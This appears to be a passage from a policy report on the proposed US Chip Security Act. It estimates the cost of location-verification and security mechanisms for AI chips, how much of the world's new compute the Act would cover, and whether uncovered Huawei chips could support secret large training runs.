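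A smaller dispute concerned which transistors to count. Designers add "dummy" transistors, which do no computing, to keep the surface of the silicon even during manufacture. The rule's software count includes passive transistors as well as active ones, so a design could fail because of its dummies. The association asked BIS to leave them out. That would be reasonable if the count is meant to measure computing power, but a foundry would then have to tell dummies from working transistors in a customer's file.

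BIS estimated that the original rule would bring 375 extra licence applications and about 1,700 other submissions a year, which would take 385 hours in total. That is less than 15 minutes each, and it covers only the paperwork. Checking a security design needs engineers, and certification would add further costs. BIS needed eight more months to process applications about companies' ownership and records, so it would struggle to assess circuits without more staff. The Information Technology Industry Council, which opposes the Chip Security Act, supports a $215 million budget increase for BIS.

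A more general complaint was that export rules lead foreign customers to "design out" American technology. At the factory level, a customer would do this by choosing a foundry that does not apply the condition. If the customer needs advanced AI chips in large numbers, that foundry would have to be Chinese.

### Factories that would refuse

SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, would not follow an American rule requiring a governance mechanism in them. The United States put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 and already regards its advanced production for Huawei as a breach of export controls, so SMIC has no reason to add a tracking circuit to the chips. The Chinese government, which has complained about possible backdoors in Nvidia's chips, would probably forbid it to do so.

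The United States also has little left to threaten SMIC with, since it has already cut the company off from the most advanced manufacturing tools. Washington could offer to restore access in exchange for compliance, but that would help SMIC make more and better chips, which the existing controls are meant to prevent. CSIS adds that American authority over foreign factories depends on their use of American technology. If Chinese foundries replaced their American tools with domestic ones, their chips might not be covered by American export law at all.

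For now, this gap is a small share of the world's new AI computing power because SMIC's capacity is limited. A condition that TSMC, Samsung and Intel all enforced would probably cover more than nine-tenths of that power, but nearly all of Huawei's chips would stay beyond the reach of American inspectors.

The November amendment may shrink the uncovered share at first. About a million of the domestic AI chips that Chinese companies were due to have in 2026 came from factories abroad. Designers who lose TSMC will have to compete with Huawei for space at SMIC, where an extra order for one company delays another's. In the longer run, they will also add to SMIC's customers and give it more money to expand. A mechanism condition at TSMC would push far fewer Chinese designers to SMIC, because the November rule has already turned most of them away from TSMC.

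## What a universal mandate would cost

A factory can refuse chips that lack a governance mechanism, but the companies that design the chips would have to build the mechanism and pay for it. Nobody has published a full estimate of the cost of a rule that every AI chip vendor must meet. The nearest official figure comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), CBO estimates that the House committee's version of the Act would require ten more staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

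That is only what the government would spend. CBO also has to tell Congress when a bill would force companies to spend more than $214 million a year, but it does not count the cost of meeting export licence conditions, because no company is entitled to a licence. It therefore counted only the duty to give BIS information on request, which it expected to cost companies little. A universal mandate would also bind chips that never leave the United States, so CBO would have to count the cost of engineering the mechanism. The $214 million threshold works out to about $36 a chip across the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is due to make in 2026.

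The table prices the three levels of mechanism. The engineering and audit figures are assumptions, explained below.

| Cost item | Audits and attestations | Location check by software or firmware | New security hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off engineering per chip family | None | About $4 million | About $20 million |
| Silicon and speed lost | None | Negligible | Under $1 of silicon, but possibly several per cent of speed |
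| Certification | Approval of the auditors | $200,000 or more | $200,000 or more, with harder tests |
| Running costs per year | About $30,000 per site | $2.5 million to $12.5 million for a worldwide network | The same network, plus any extra monitoring |
| False alarms and repair | Servers away for repair | Slow or rerouted networks | Chips that lock when nobody has tampered with them |
| Delay to product launches | None | About six months, once | Two to three years, unless the vendor adds it to a planned new generation |

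### Audits and attestations

Audits don't require changes to the chip, so nearly all their cost is labour. If each visit takes two inspectors and each inspector manages 40 visits a year, salaries come to $12,000 a visit at CBO's figure of $240,000 a person. Travel might bring the total to $15,000. Two visits a year would cost $30,000 per site, however many chips it held. That is about $417 a chip for a company with a single 72-chip rack, $30 for one with 1,000 chips and 30 cents for one with 100,000.

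If all of Nvidia's 2026 chips went to sites with 1,000 chips each, the visits would cost $177 million a year. The ten extra staff in CBO's estimate could make 200 of the 11,800 visits if they did nothing else. The actual cost would be lower because the largest data centres hold far more than 1,000 chips.

Attestations cost much less for a big cloud company, which already keeps an inventory. It would still need records of every server sent out for repair, since the bill's attestations cover repairs too. The companies most likely to pay for inspectors are therefore small foreign operators, which also have the fewest chips to spread the cost over.

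### A location check in software or firmware

Nvidia's recent chips already have the parts for a location check. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute and a former Intel firmware engineer, said he did not think the update to enable it would be much work for Nvidia, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. Twenty engineers, each paid $400,000 a year, would cost $4 million over that time.

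Each chip family with different firmware would need its own version of the mechanism, and a start-up whose chip has no protected key could not add one with an update. Customers would also have work to do. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an implementation plan, explains that most AI accelerators cannot run the exchange of signed messages themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server has to relay the messages and the owner has to open the firewall to them.

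#### Landmark servers

Cost estimates for the landmark servers differ by a factor of ten or more. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* put the cost of setting up a system of at most several dozen servers and running it for several years at under $1 million. A later IAPS estimate, which Transformer reported, was 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

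The gap probably reflects how precisely the check has to locate a chip. A few servers per continent can show that a chip in Brazil is not in China, but locating chips to within 100 kilometres took 80 landmarks in one European study and 450 in an American one. The number of chips hardly matters, because 5.9 million chips each answering 20 pings four times a day would produce about 5,500 pings a second across the whole network.

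Even at $12.5 million a year, the network would cost about $2 per chip, a fourteenth of the audit bill in the example above. It would also need protection from attackers. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 kilometres.

#### False alarms

Internet delays are only loosely related to distance. In an example from IAPS, a message from Seoul takes about as long to make the round trip to Shanghai (356 milliseconds) as to Bratislava (349 milliseconds), although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. The operators therefore have to measure the delays between landmarks regularly and update their calculations.

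If the system checked 5.9 million chips once a day and got a wrong result for one in 10,000, it would raise 590 false alarms a day, or about 215,000 a year. At an hour of staff time each, they would cost about $25 million a year, twice as much as the servers. The implementation plan recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days, which would remove most of these alarms. The rest would tend to come in batches that one phone call might explain, since one rerouted cable could delay replies from an entire data centre. The House Rules Committee text also calls for the Secretary of Commerce to allow reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism before anyone must report a failure.

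### New security hardware

Some mechanisms, such as the flexHEG design, need new circuits and a tamper-proof case. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, accepts that tamper-proof hardware would probably need "significant additional R&D". Twenty-five engineers working for two years at $400,000 a year each would cost $20 million.

The silicon for a security block is cheap. If an advanced wafer costs $18,000 and has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, each square millimetre costs about 37 cents. A one-square-millimetre block would cost less than a dollar even if half the chips on the wafer were faulty.

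Time is a bigger problem. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, according to Transformer. A vendor can include them in its next generation of chips at modest cost. If the rule took effect sooner, the vendor would have to stop selling its current chips or pay for a redesign. New masks, the stencils that print a chip's circuits, cost tens of millions of dollars for a leading-edge manufacturing process.

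#### Lost speed

Any loss of chip speed could cost more than the rest of the mandate. If 5.9 million chips worth $40,000 each lose 1% of their speed, buyers lose about $2.4 billion worth of computing power, more than a hundred times the assumed engineering cost.

The best evidence on how a mandate would affect chip speed comes from confidential computing, a mode in which a GPU keeps data encrypted so that the data centre's owner cannot read it. Nvidia's prototype location check relies on the same security functions, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025), but needs only the part that proves a chip's identity. It avoids the main source of delay because it does not have to encrypt the customer's work.

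That delay arises when data enters or leaves the GPU. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a "bounce buffer", which holds encrypted data on its way between the protected software and the GPU. In 2024, researchers at Phala Network, a confidential-computing company, measured the performance loss on an H100. It was below 7% for most ordinary requests to language models. For large models and long texts it was close to zero, because the GPU spent most of its time computing.

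Training can slow down much more. Researchers at the University of Southern California found in 2025 that training steps on four GPUs took eight times as long on average when the chips had to encrypt everything they sent one another. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips, which encrypt those links in hardware, run at nearly full speed. A universal rule requiring encrypted links would therefore barely slow Blackwell chips, but it could make a chip without such hardware almost useless for training.

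#### Chips that lock by mistake

A case that disables the chip when somebody opens it will sometimes also disable it because of a technician's work or a cooling fault. If that happened to one chip in 10,000 each year, Nvidia's customers would lose 590 chips worth $23.6 million, or $4 for every chip sold. Repair shops would also need authority to open cases, which would give smugglers a reason to bribe them.

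### Certification

Regulators would want independent evidence that a chip protects its signing key. In the United States the usual standard is FIPS 140-3, which has four levels of security for cryptographic modules. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviews the laboratory's report.

NIST charges $16,000 to $19,000 to review a new module, depending on the level, and up to $5,500 for an update. Laboratories and consultants cost far more. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, a study of security-hardware makers, says the total can easily exceed $200,000 and that the process takes 18 to 30 months. A $200,000 certification would add about 3 cents per chip if spread over 5.9 million chips, or $20 per chip if spread over 10,000.

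The wait for security validation would matter more to a chipmaker than the fee. Nvidia's H100 went on sale in 2022. It appears on NIST's list of products in laboratory testing from February 2024 until at least mid-2025, according to sec-certs' copy of the list, *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*. It has since passed at Level 2, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. If a rule had banned sales until then, Nvidia could not have sold the H100 during the years when it was the company's leading chip.

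Much of the delay used to come from queueing. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, an Amazon security module spent 377 days with NIST up to June 2026, including 301 days waiting for its turn and 25 in the main review. NIST (2026) acknowledged in April that it had historically struggled to review submissions as fast as they arrived.

The queue has since become shorter. An Nvidia security module that joined it on 21 August 2026 was in review by 16 September. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 24 November had 182 modules, and those in review had all entered that stage on or after 30 July. If a universal mandate brought in 30 vendors with two chip families each, the list would grow by a third. NIST could issue provisional certificates to avoid holding up sales, as it did for modules that joined the queue before January 2024.

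Many governments use Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. Bauer Group's *European Cybersecurity Certificate (EUCC)* estimates that certification under the European Union's scheme takes 12 to 24 months for a middling level of assurance, including 6 to 12 months for the evaluation itself. QIMA, which runs a test laboratory, advertises four-month evaluations in *Common Criteria in 2026*. Certificates typically last three to five years, but a significant change to the product requires a new evaluation. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, so regulators would do better to certify a security block that stays the same from one chip to the next.

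### Who bears a fixed cost

The engineering costs about the same whether a company sells ten thousand chips or six million. The table divides an assumed programme cost of $20 million by one year's output. The last column shows the result if shared designs cut that cost to $5 million.

| Vendor | Chips in a year | Cost per chip at $20 million | Cost per chip at $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (2026) | 5.9 million | $3.40 | $0.85 |
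| Huawei (2026) | 1.5 million | $13 | $3.30 |
| Cambricon (2025) | 142,000 | $141 | $35 |
| A start-up | 10,000 | $2,000 | $500 |

The mandate would cost Nvidia $3.40 per chip, less than 0.01% of a $40,000 price. It would cost the start-up $2,000 per chip, or 10% of a $20,000 price, and the start-up could not easily raise that price because buyers would compare its chip with Nvidia's. Huawei's cost, like Nvidia's, is small, so it would not be a serious obstacle for Huawei if China ever agreed to a common rule.

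Delay would hurt the start-up even more. If it spends $10 million a month and waits six months for a certificate before it can sell anything, it loses $60 million, three times the cost of the programme. Some start-ups would sell themselves to larger companies or avoid data-centre chips. Buyers would then have fewer alternatives to Nvidia, and prices could rise by far more than $3.40. Nvidia might gain from a universal rule, so its opposition to mandates probably has more to do with foreign customers than with engineering costs.

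Lawmakers could exempt each vendor's first 10,000 chips, but a buyer could then assemble a large cluster from several exempt vendors, defeating the purpose of a universal mandate. A subsidy would avoid that gap. The House Rules Committee text already directs the Secretary to develop incentives for companies to adopt mechanisms, and paying the full $20 million for each of 20 small vendors would cost $400 million.

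### What shared designs would save

Giving small vendors the parts would be cheaper. The most important part is the root of trust, which EY's *Hardware-Based Root of Trust as the Foundation of Digital Security* defines as the smallest and most protected component of a system, from which its other security functions start. It holds the secret key, checks the firmware before the chip starts up and signs statements about the chip's condition, all of which a location check needs.

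Companies have already published such designs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra, a root of trust that designers can build into data-centre chips. A group led by Google and the British non-profit lowRISC developed OpenTitan, which can also work as a separate chip. Anyone can use these designs without paying a licence fee, and outside researchers can check them for faults.

A start-up that used Caliptra would avoid most of the cost of designing and checking the security block. It would still have to connect the block to the rest of its chip, install the keys during manufacture and support the software for years. Sharing the landmark servers would save just as much. A vendor with 10,000 chips would pay $250 to $1,250 per chip each year to run its own worldwide network, but only a couple of dollars per chip for its part of a shared one.

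Shared designs help less with unusual chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* points out that the right solution depends on the precision required and on how much power, performance and cost a chip can spare. An analog laptop chip has much less to spare than a data-centre GPU that draws more than a kilowatt.

### One flaw in every chip

A shared design would save money, but a flaw in it could affect every chip that used it. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University disclosed a flaw, ROCA, in a code library from the German chipmaker Infineon. The library generated keys whose private half an attacker could work out from the public half. It had been in use since at least 2012, and the affected products included security chips in laptops from several manufacturers and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Estonia had to suspend the cards'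 certificates until their holders updated them. Products with the flaw had passed both FIPS and Common Criteria evaluations, so certification would not guarantee that a universal mechanism was safe.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a similar worry about American systems. The US government, the armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure use the same chips, so an attacker who learned to exploit the mechanism abroad might be able to locate or even disable theirs.

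If the keys for a location check leaked, smugglers could fake replies until the vendors replaced the keys, but the chips would keep working. A kill switch flaw that shut chips down would cost far more. A $40,000 chip with a four-year life costs about $27 a day whether or not it works, so a one-day shutdown of 5.9 million chips would waste about $160 million.

Using two unrelated designs would roughly halve the damage from any one flaw. It would raise Nvidia's engineering cost from $3.40 to $6.80 a chip, a small price for that protection. Start-ups could each pick one of two approved open designs and pay no more than if only one were approved.

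### A standard that rivals would accept

The United States and China have already argued over a compulsory security standard for Wi-Fi, a much smaller matter than a device that reports on a country's AI chips. In 2003 China announced that all Wi-Fi equipment sold there would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security system. It gave the encryption method to only about two dozen Chinese companies, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of them and perhaps show it their own designs. Intel said it would stop selling some Wi-Fi chips in China, the American government protested, and in 2004 China postponed the rule indefinitely.

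Existing agreements to recognise certificates across borders do not cover all the countries that matter most here. According to Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products*, members of a European agreement recognise one another's certificates, so a product approved in the Netherlands does not need a second evaluation in Germany. A wider agreement includes the United States but not China, which has its own version of the standard and its own encryption algorithms.

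Chinese companies submit products to the American programme. NIST's November list of modules includes one from Alibaba Cloud and one from Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker that has been on the US Entity List since 2019. They do so voluntarily because customers ask for the certificate. A Huawei accelerator would be different because examiners would need to see circuits that Huawei regards as secret and that American officials would like to study for other reasons. Nvidia would be just as reluctant to open its designs to a Chinese laboratory.

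Paying both the United States and China to certify every chip design would be affordable. At $200,000 each, the two certificates would add 7 cents to the cost of an Nvidia chip and $40 to the cost of a start-up's. But each country's examiners would learn about weaknesses in the other's chips, and their government might prefer to exploit those weaknesses rather than report them.

Monitoring a data centre from outside would keep chip designs secret. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway on the cables leading out of a data centre. Passive splitters would copy the light in the fibres, and the gateway would remove hidden messages from the traffic so that a developer could not secretly export the results of undeclared work. Neither side would need to trust a processor built by the other. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing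 a small team, but a working system would need a guarded gateway at every monitored data centre.

### The totals on each side

The industry says the cost would be high but has not published a figure. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the proposed features "complex, costly, and unproven". In July 2025 trade groups told Congress that tracking requirements could come "at too great a cost". The groups' larger concern is lost sales. A 1% fall in Nvidia's revenue would cost the company far more than any engineering programme described in this section.

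Supporters of the Chip Security Act estimate the cost of something narrower than a universal mandate. IAPS's figure of under $1 million covers only the kind of software update that CAIS Action Fund has in mind. That estimate is reasonable for Nvidia, even if the servers cost ten times as much as IAPS first thought. It does not include the costs of a start-up whose chips lack a root of trust, of tamper-proof hardware, or of a standard that both Washington and Beijing would accept.

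The Commerce Department's first report to Congress under the Chip Security Act would have to cover the costs of possible mechanisms. Its later assessments would also have to estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale. A $20 million programme would be poor value if smugglers could evade it for $1 million, and good value if evasion cost them more than the premium that restricted chips earn in China.

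## How much control remains when some compute is uncovered

A rule that leaves some chips out may achieve a good deal or almost nothing, depending on what officials want from it. If they want to keep American chips out of China, every smuggled chip the rule stops helps. If they want to know where most large-scale computing happens, they need to account for a large share of the world's computing power. If they want to be sure nobody can train a dangerous model in secret, a single uncovered cluster could be enough to train one.

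### How much new computing power the Act would cover

The Chip Security Act is not yet law, so this section estimates how much of 2026's new computing power it would have covered if it had been in force all year. The estimate starts with Nvidia's output of 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's 880,000. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and gets most of them through the chip company Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. I guess that it shipped 0.75 million in the first quarter and 2.25 million in the last, for a total of 6 million. If world sales grew 2.5 times from 2025, they should reach about 33 million, which leaves about 3 million for Amazon, AMD and smaller makers.

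The Act would not apply to chips in the United States or to Chinese chips. The United States received 78% of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on customs data. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce, which would put their combined output at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

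| Item | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of world sales |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 23 | 70% |
| Google | 6 | 18% |
| Huawei | 0.9 | 3% |
| Amazon, AMD and others | 3.1 | 9% |
| World total | 33 | 100% |
| Minus chips in the United States | 25.7 | 78% |
| Minus Chinese companies' chips | 1.1 | 3% |
| Chips the Act would cover | 6.2 | 19% |

The Act would therefore cover less than a fifth of the world's new computing power but about 85% of what goes outside the United States. If the American share were 72%, its average since 2022, the Act would cover 25% of the world total and 88% of the foreign total.

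These figures are rough. The sales data behind them leave out gaming cards, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of Nvidia's Blackwell sales up to October 2025 was about 15% below Nvidia's own figure. Errors of that size would not change the overall conclusion. The chips sold before the rule matter more, because even a year after the Act's requirement took effect, it would cover only about half of the computing power outside the United States if sales kept growing at the same rate.

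### Keeping American chips out of China

The benefit of stopping smugglers depends on how much of China's computing power they supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk article reached nearly the same figure by estimating how much computing power Chinese AI companies need. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second figure depends on the assumption that China uses only 20% of its chips' capacity. The article found a minimum need of 558,000 H100-equivalents, so at 40% the total would be 1.4 million.

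Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about a quarter of ChinaTalk's total and about a third of Epoch AI's own. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) said on 4 December that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. A data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The 1.5 gigawatts would therefore equal roughly 1.1 to 1.4 million H100s if it refers to whole data centres, or twice that, well above Epoch AI's upper estimate, if it refers to the chips alone.

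Suppose that location checks stopped 70% of smuggling, and that smuggled chips make up between a quarter and a third of China's computing power. China would eventually have about 17% to 23% less computing power than it otherwise would. Buyers of smuggled chips would want to replace them with Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei cannot make many more until it finds more memory. Substitution would therefore undo little of this reduction for the next year or two.

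Two other channels could outweigh it. The first is legal sales. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 licensing rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. A million H200s would provide more computing power than all the Ascends Huawei will make in 2026. Actual deliveries have been far smaller, mostly because Beijing and Washington kept obstructing each other.

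China can also rent computing power. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's computing power by more than 60%. That is about three times what China would lose from a successful crackdown on smuggling, and a location check would not detect any of it. The House Rules Committee text tells the Secretary of Commerce to look for mechanisms that show whether someone has illegally diverted or "accessed" a chip, but the duty that follows mentions only diversion. To limit China's computing power, officials have to control licences and remote access as well as smuggling.

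### Knowing where large-scale computing takes place

Officials who want to know where the world's AI computing power is can tolerate some gaps in their information. The bill would let the Secretary keep a record of covered products, including each one's location and current end-user, and require companies in the supply chain to supply the information. It would not make anyone register chips in the United States. If the record were complete, and if officials could find the chips in the United States through company accounts and electricity contracts, they would know where about 97% of the computing power added in 2026 was.

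Concentrated ownership makes control easier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips.

Public data on the world's AI computing power is incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of 500 machines that captures only 10% to 20% of global capacity, and Epoch AI's tracking of large data centres also covers a minority of it. A government record of exported chips would therefore add a good deal, even if it left out every Chinese chip.

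Some uncovered chips are easy to find by other means. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. It uses Ascend chips, which send no reports to the US government. Analysts worked out when each building opened from satellite pictures of moving fans on the cooling towers, water vapour above them and cars parked outside. The first building to open drew an estimated 42 megawatts, about four times the level at which satellites can reliably spot a data centre. Ascends need about five times as much power as Nvidia's chips for the same training work, so a developer who switches to them to avoid tracking ends up with a data centre that is easier to spot.

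A record of where chips are would reveal little about what people do with them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all of theirs. If the record listed Microsoft as the end-user of a group of chips, officials would still have to ask Microsoft who was training a model on them.

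### Whether someone could train a dangerous model in secret

The share of compute a rule covers is a misleading measure of control when one large training run is enough to cause harm. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, but Cunningham calculates that 27,000 of its Ascend 950DTs could finish a pre-training run on the scale of Kimi K3 in 90 days. Those chips have about as much computing power as 13,600 H100s, or 0.04% of the total sold worldwide in 2026. A rule would have to cover more than 99.96% of a year's sales to leave less than that uncovered.

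Huawei should make about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, enough for twelve such clusters on paper. The real number is lower for several reasons:

- Cunningham's estimate has a wide range. At the slow end, finishing in 90 days would take about 81,000 chips, which reduces the twelve clusters to four.
- The final run is only part of the work. If each project tied up the 50,000 to 100,000 chips that Cunningham thinks a laboratory would need, the supply would be enough for three to six of them.
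- Huawei designed the 950DT partly for writing answers to users, and Chinese companies need many of the chips for that.
- The 950DT only reaches customers late in 2026, and a quarter of the expected output depends on smuggled memory.
- Large clusters need buildings. One at Horinger, with room for about 100,000 accelerators, should open around February 2028, and earlier ones there took about two years to build.

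Chinese developers could probably support one or two such projects on 950DTs in 2027. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important runs. But for someone trying to prevent every dangerous run, one cluster is not much better than twelve.

The developer would also have to keep the run secret. If a 950DT draws as much power as a 910C, 27,000 of them would need a site of nearly 40 megawatts, which satellites could probably find. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers. Inspectors would have to go inside to find out, and China has not agreed to such inspections.

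A lower cap on training compute would make prohibited runs much easier to hide. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twenty-fourth of Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3. At the same speed, about 1,100 Ascend 950DTs could reach that level in 90 days at a site drawing less than 2 megawatts. Huawei's 2026 output would supply more than 280 such clusters.

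Developers of more efficient models also have less hardware to hide. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. Cunningham estimates that training Kimi K3 took only a quarter of that. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. A government that defines a dangerous run by its size would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time, more small clusters of uncovered chips would be large enough for a run that exceeds it.

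### What the cost penalty means in lost time

Buying Ascends instead of Nvidia chips costs about four to five times as much for the same training work, and one and a half times as much for running finished models. These penalties can be converted into delay. If a company's computing budget grows by a factor *g* each year, and it has to pay *k* times as much for the same work, it falls behind by:

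delay in years = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Chinese companies' computing power has probably grown more slowly, because their share of the world total has fallen. The table therefore also shows the delay for growth by a factor of 1.5 a year.

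| Cost penalty | Delay if computing power grows 2.5 times a year | Delay if it grows 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (running models) | 5 months | 12 months |
| 4 times (training, low estimate) | 18 months | 41 months |
| 5 times (training, high estimate) | 21 months | 48 months |

This assumes that the company could otherwise buy Nvidia chips at the normal price. Chinese companies that pay smugglers' prices have already lost much of the advantage of buying Nvidia chips, so losing their smuggled supply would delay them less than the table suggests.

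The delay to a single run matters less than the experiments a laboratory has to give up. In a year, 27,000 Ascend 950DTs can do about four times the work of a K3-scale run, which is not quite enough to develop one such model if the final run takes a fifth of the project's compute. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could do 32 to 40 times the work, enough for six to eight projects. A laboratory with the Nvidia chips could abandon several failed designs and still release a good model, while one with Ascends would have to get its first design right.

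How much this matters depends on who is buying:

| Buyer | Effect of having to use Ascends | Is it decisive? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company competing with the best American models | Far fewer experiments, and a delay of a year and a half or more | Usually |
| A company that only runs finished models | Chips cost about half as much again | Rarely |
| A state laboratory that wants one capable model | About $540 million of chips for a 90-day final run, plus the cost of experiments | No |
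| A cloud company outside China that sells training time | Prices several times those of its rivals | Yes, so it would keep buying Nvidia chips |

The state laboratory is the difficult case because it can accept a delay, has no customers to lose and may be the developer whose work worries American officials most. A criminal or terrorist group would also want to avoid detection, but it could hardly raise hundreds of millions of dollars or persuade Huawei to sell it 27,000 scarce chips.

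### Evidence on controls that leak

The existing export controls on China give some idea of how well imperfect rules work. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies legally owned about 1 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling brings that to 1.7 million. If renting abroad added 60% to that, Chinese companies would have had about 2.7 million, or 13% of the world total. Smuggling and renting would have more than doubled their computing power but left them with about half as much as Google.

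That doesn't prove the controls caused the gap, since American companies also spent far more on data centres. Smuggled chips can also be valuable even if they are a small share of the world total. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which she compares to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers. But smugglers sell to many buyers, and a few thousand chips in each of a hundred places cannot easily train one large model.

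McGuire argues that the controls work and that Huawei has almost no chance of closing the gap. He writes that even a hundredfold increase in its production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures don't support so strong a claim, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But McGuire's main point still holds, because Huawei has no realistic way to increase production a hundredfold in a year. He also warns that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

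Some critics think controlling chips is nearly futile. *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if advanced AI arrives soon, new policies will come too late, and that if it arrives later, the countries that use AI well will benefit most. An addendum partly retracts this after a discussion with Erich Grunewald, whose research on smuggling appeared earlier. It accepts that export controls probably matter, even if efforts to control chip production don't.

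Timing is a serious problem for the Chip Security Act. If the bill passes this month, its requirement need not take effect until December 2027. Delaying Chinese developers by a few months would matter most if AI were advancing quickly, but in that case much of the important work might happen before the rule covered many chips. Export licence conditions and Nvidia's contract terms could take effect sooner.

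Cunningham is sceptical for a different reason. He suggests that controls increasingly affect how Chinese companies design their models and clusters, and may no longer determine whether they can build them. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 supports this, since its designers made it use less memory and arithmetic to suit weaker chips. Controls that only slow developers down can still help American companies compete with them, but are much less useful for preventing a particular model from being built.

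### What volume of foreign chips would justify a waiver

The bill's waiver depends partly on whether there is a "sufficient volume" of uncovered foreign chips. One possible threshold is the volume at which substitution would cancel out the reduction in smuggling.

If smugglers moved Epoch AI's estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents mostly in 2024 and 2025, they moved about 330,000 a year. A rule that stopped 70% of that would prevent 230,000 a year, so the mandate would increase total leakage only if it caused buyers to switch more than 230,000 a year to uncovered chips. That is just under 4% of the exports the Act would have covered in 2026, but it equals about 455,000 Ascend 950DTs, more than Huawei will make that year. It is also about a fifth of the computing power from all Chinese chipmakers, which don't have that much surplus to sell abroad.

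The Secretary could not justify a waiver on these figures today. The case could be stronger by 2030, when Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario. If a tenth of those went to foreign buyers who wanted to avoid American tracking, the loss would be five to eight times the 230,000 threshold, though smuggling might also have grown by then.

The text does not define how to measure volume, and the choice of unit could affect the result. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, according to 何. A Secretary could cite Huawei's 1.5 million chips to justify suspending the mandate, or cite Huawei's computing power, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's, to justify keeping it. Neither number measures how many buyers left because of the rule. Commerce would do better to count sales outside China in H100-equivalents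 and estimate how many of them the mandate caused.

The Secretary must also show that other powers have not solved the problem. American guidance already warns companies everywhere that using Ascend chips may break export law, so the report to Congress would need evidence that buyers were ignoring the warning. Powers over sales within China are weak, and the Secretary could truthfully report that they had failed to reduce the number of Chinese chips there. Waiving the mandate would not reduce that number either, because those chips' buyers cannot freely choose Nvidia's. A large volume of uncovered chips would give someone trying to prevent secret training runs a reason to widen the rule.

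The Secretary's yearly assessments should pay most attention to Chinese companies' supply of high-bandwidth memory, because current sales alone would show a rise in Huawei's exports too late. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. They expect that capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If Chinese companies solved their memory shortage, Huawei could have many more chips to sell abroad within a year or two.
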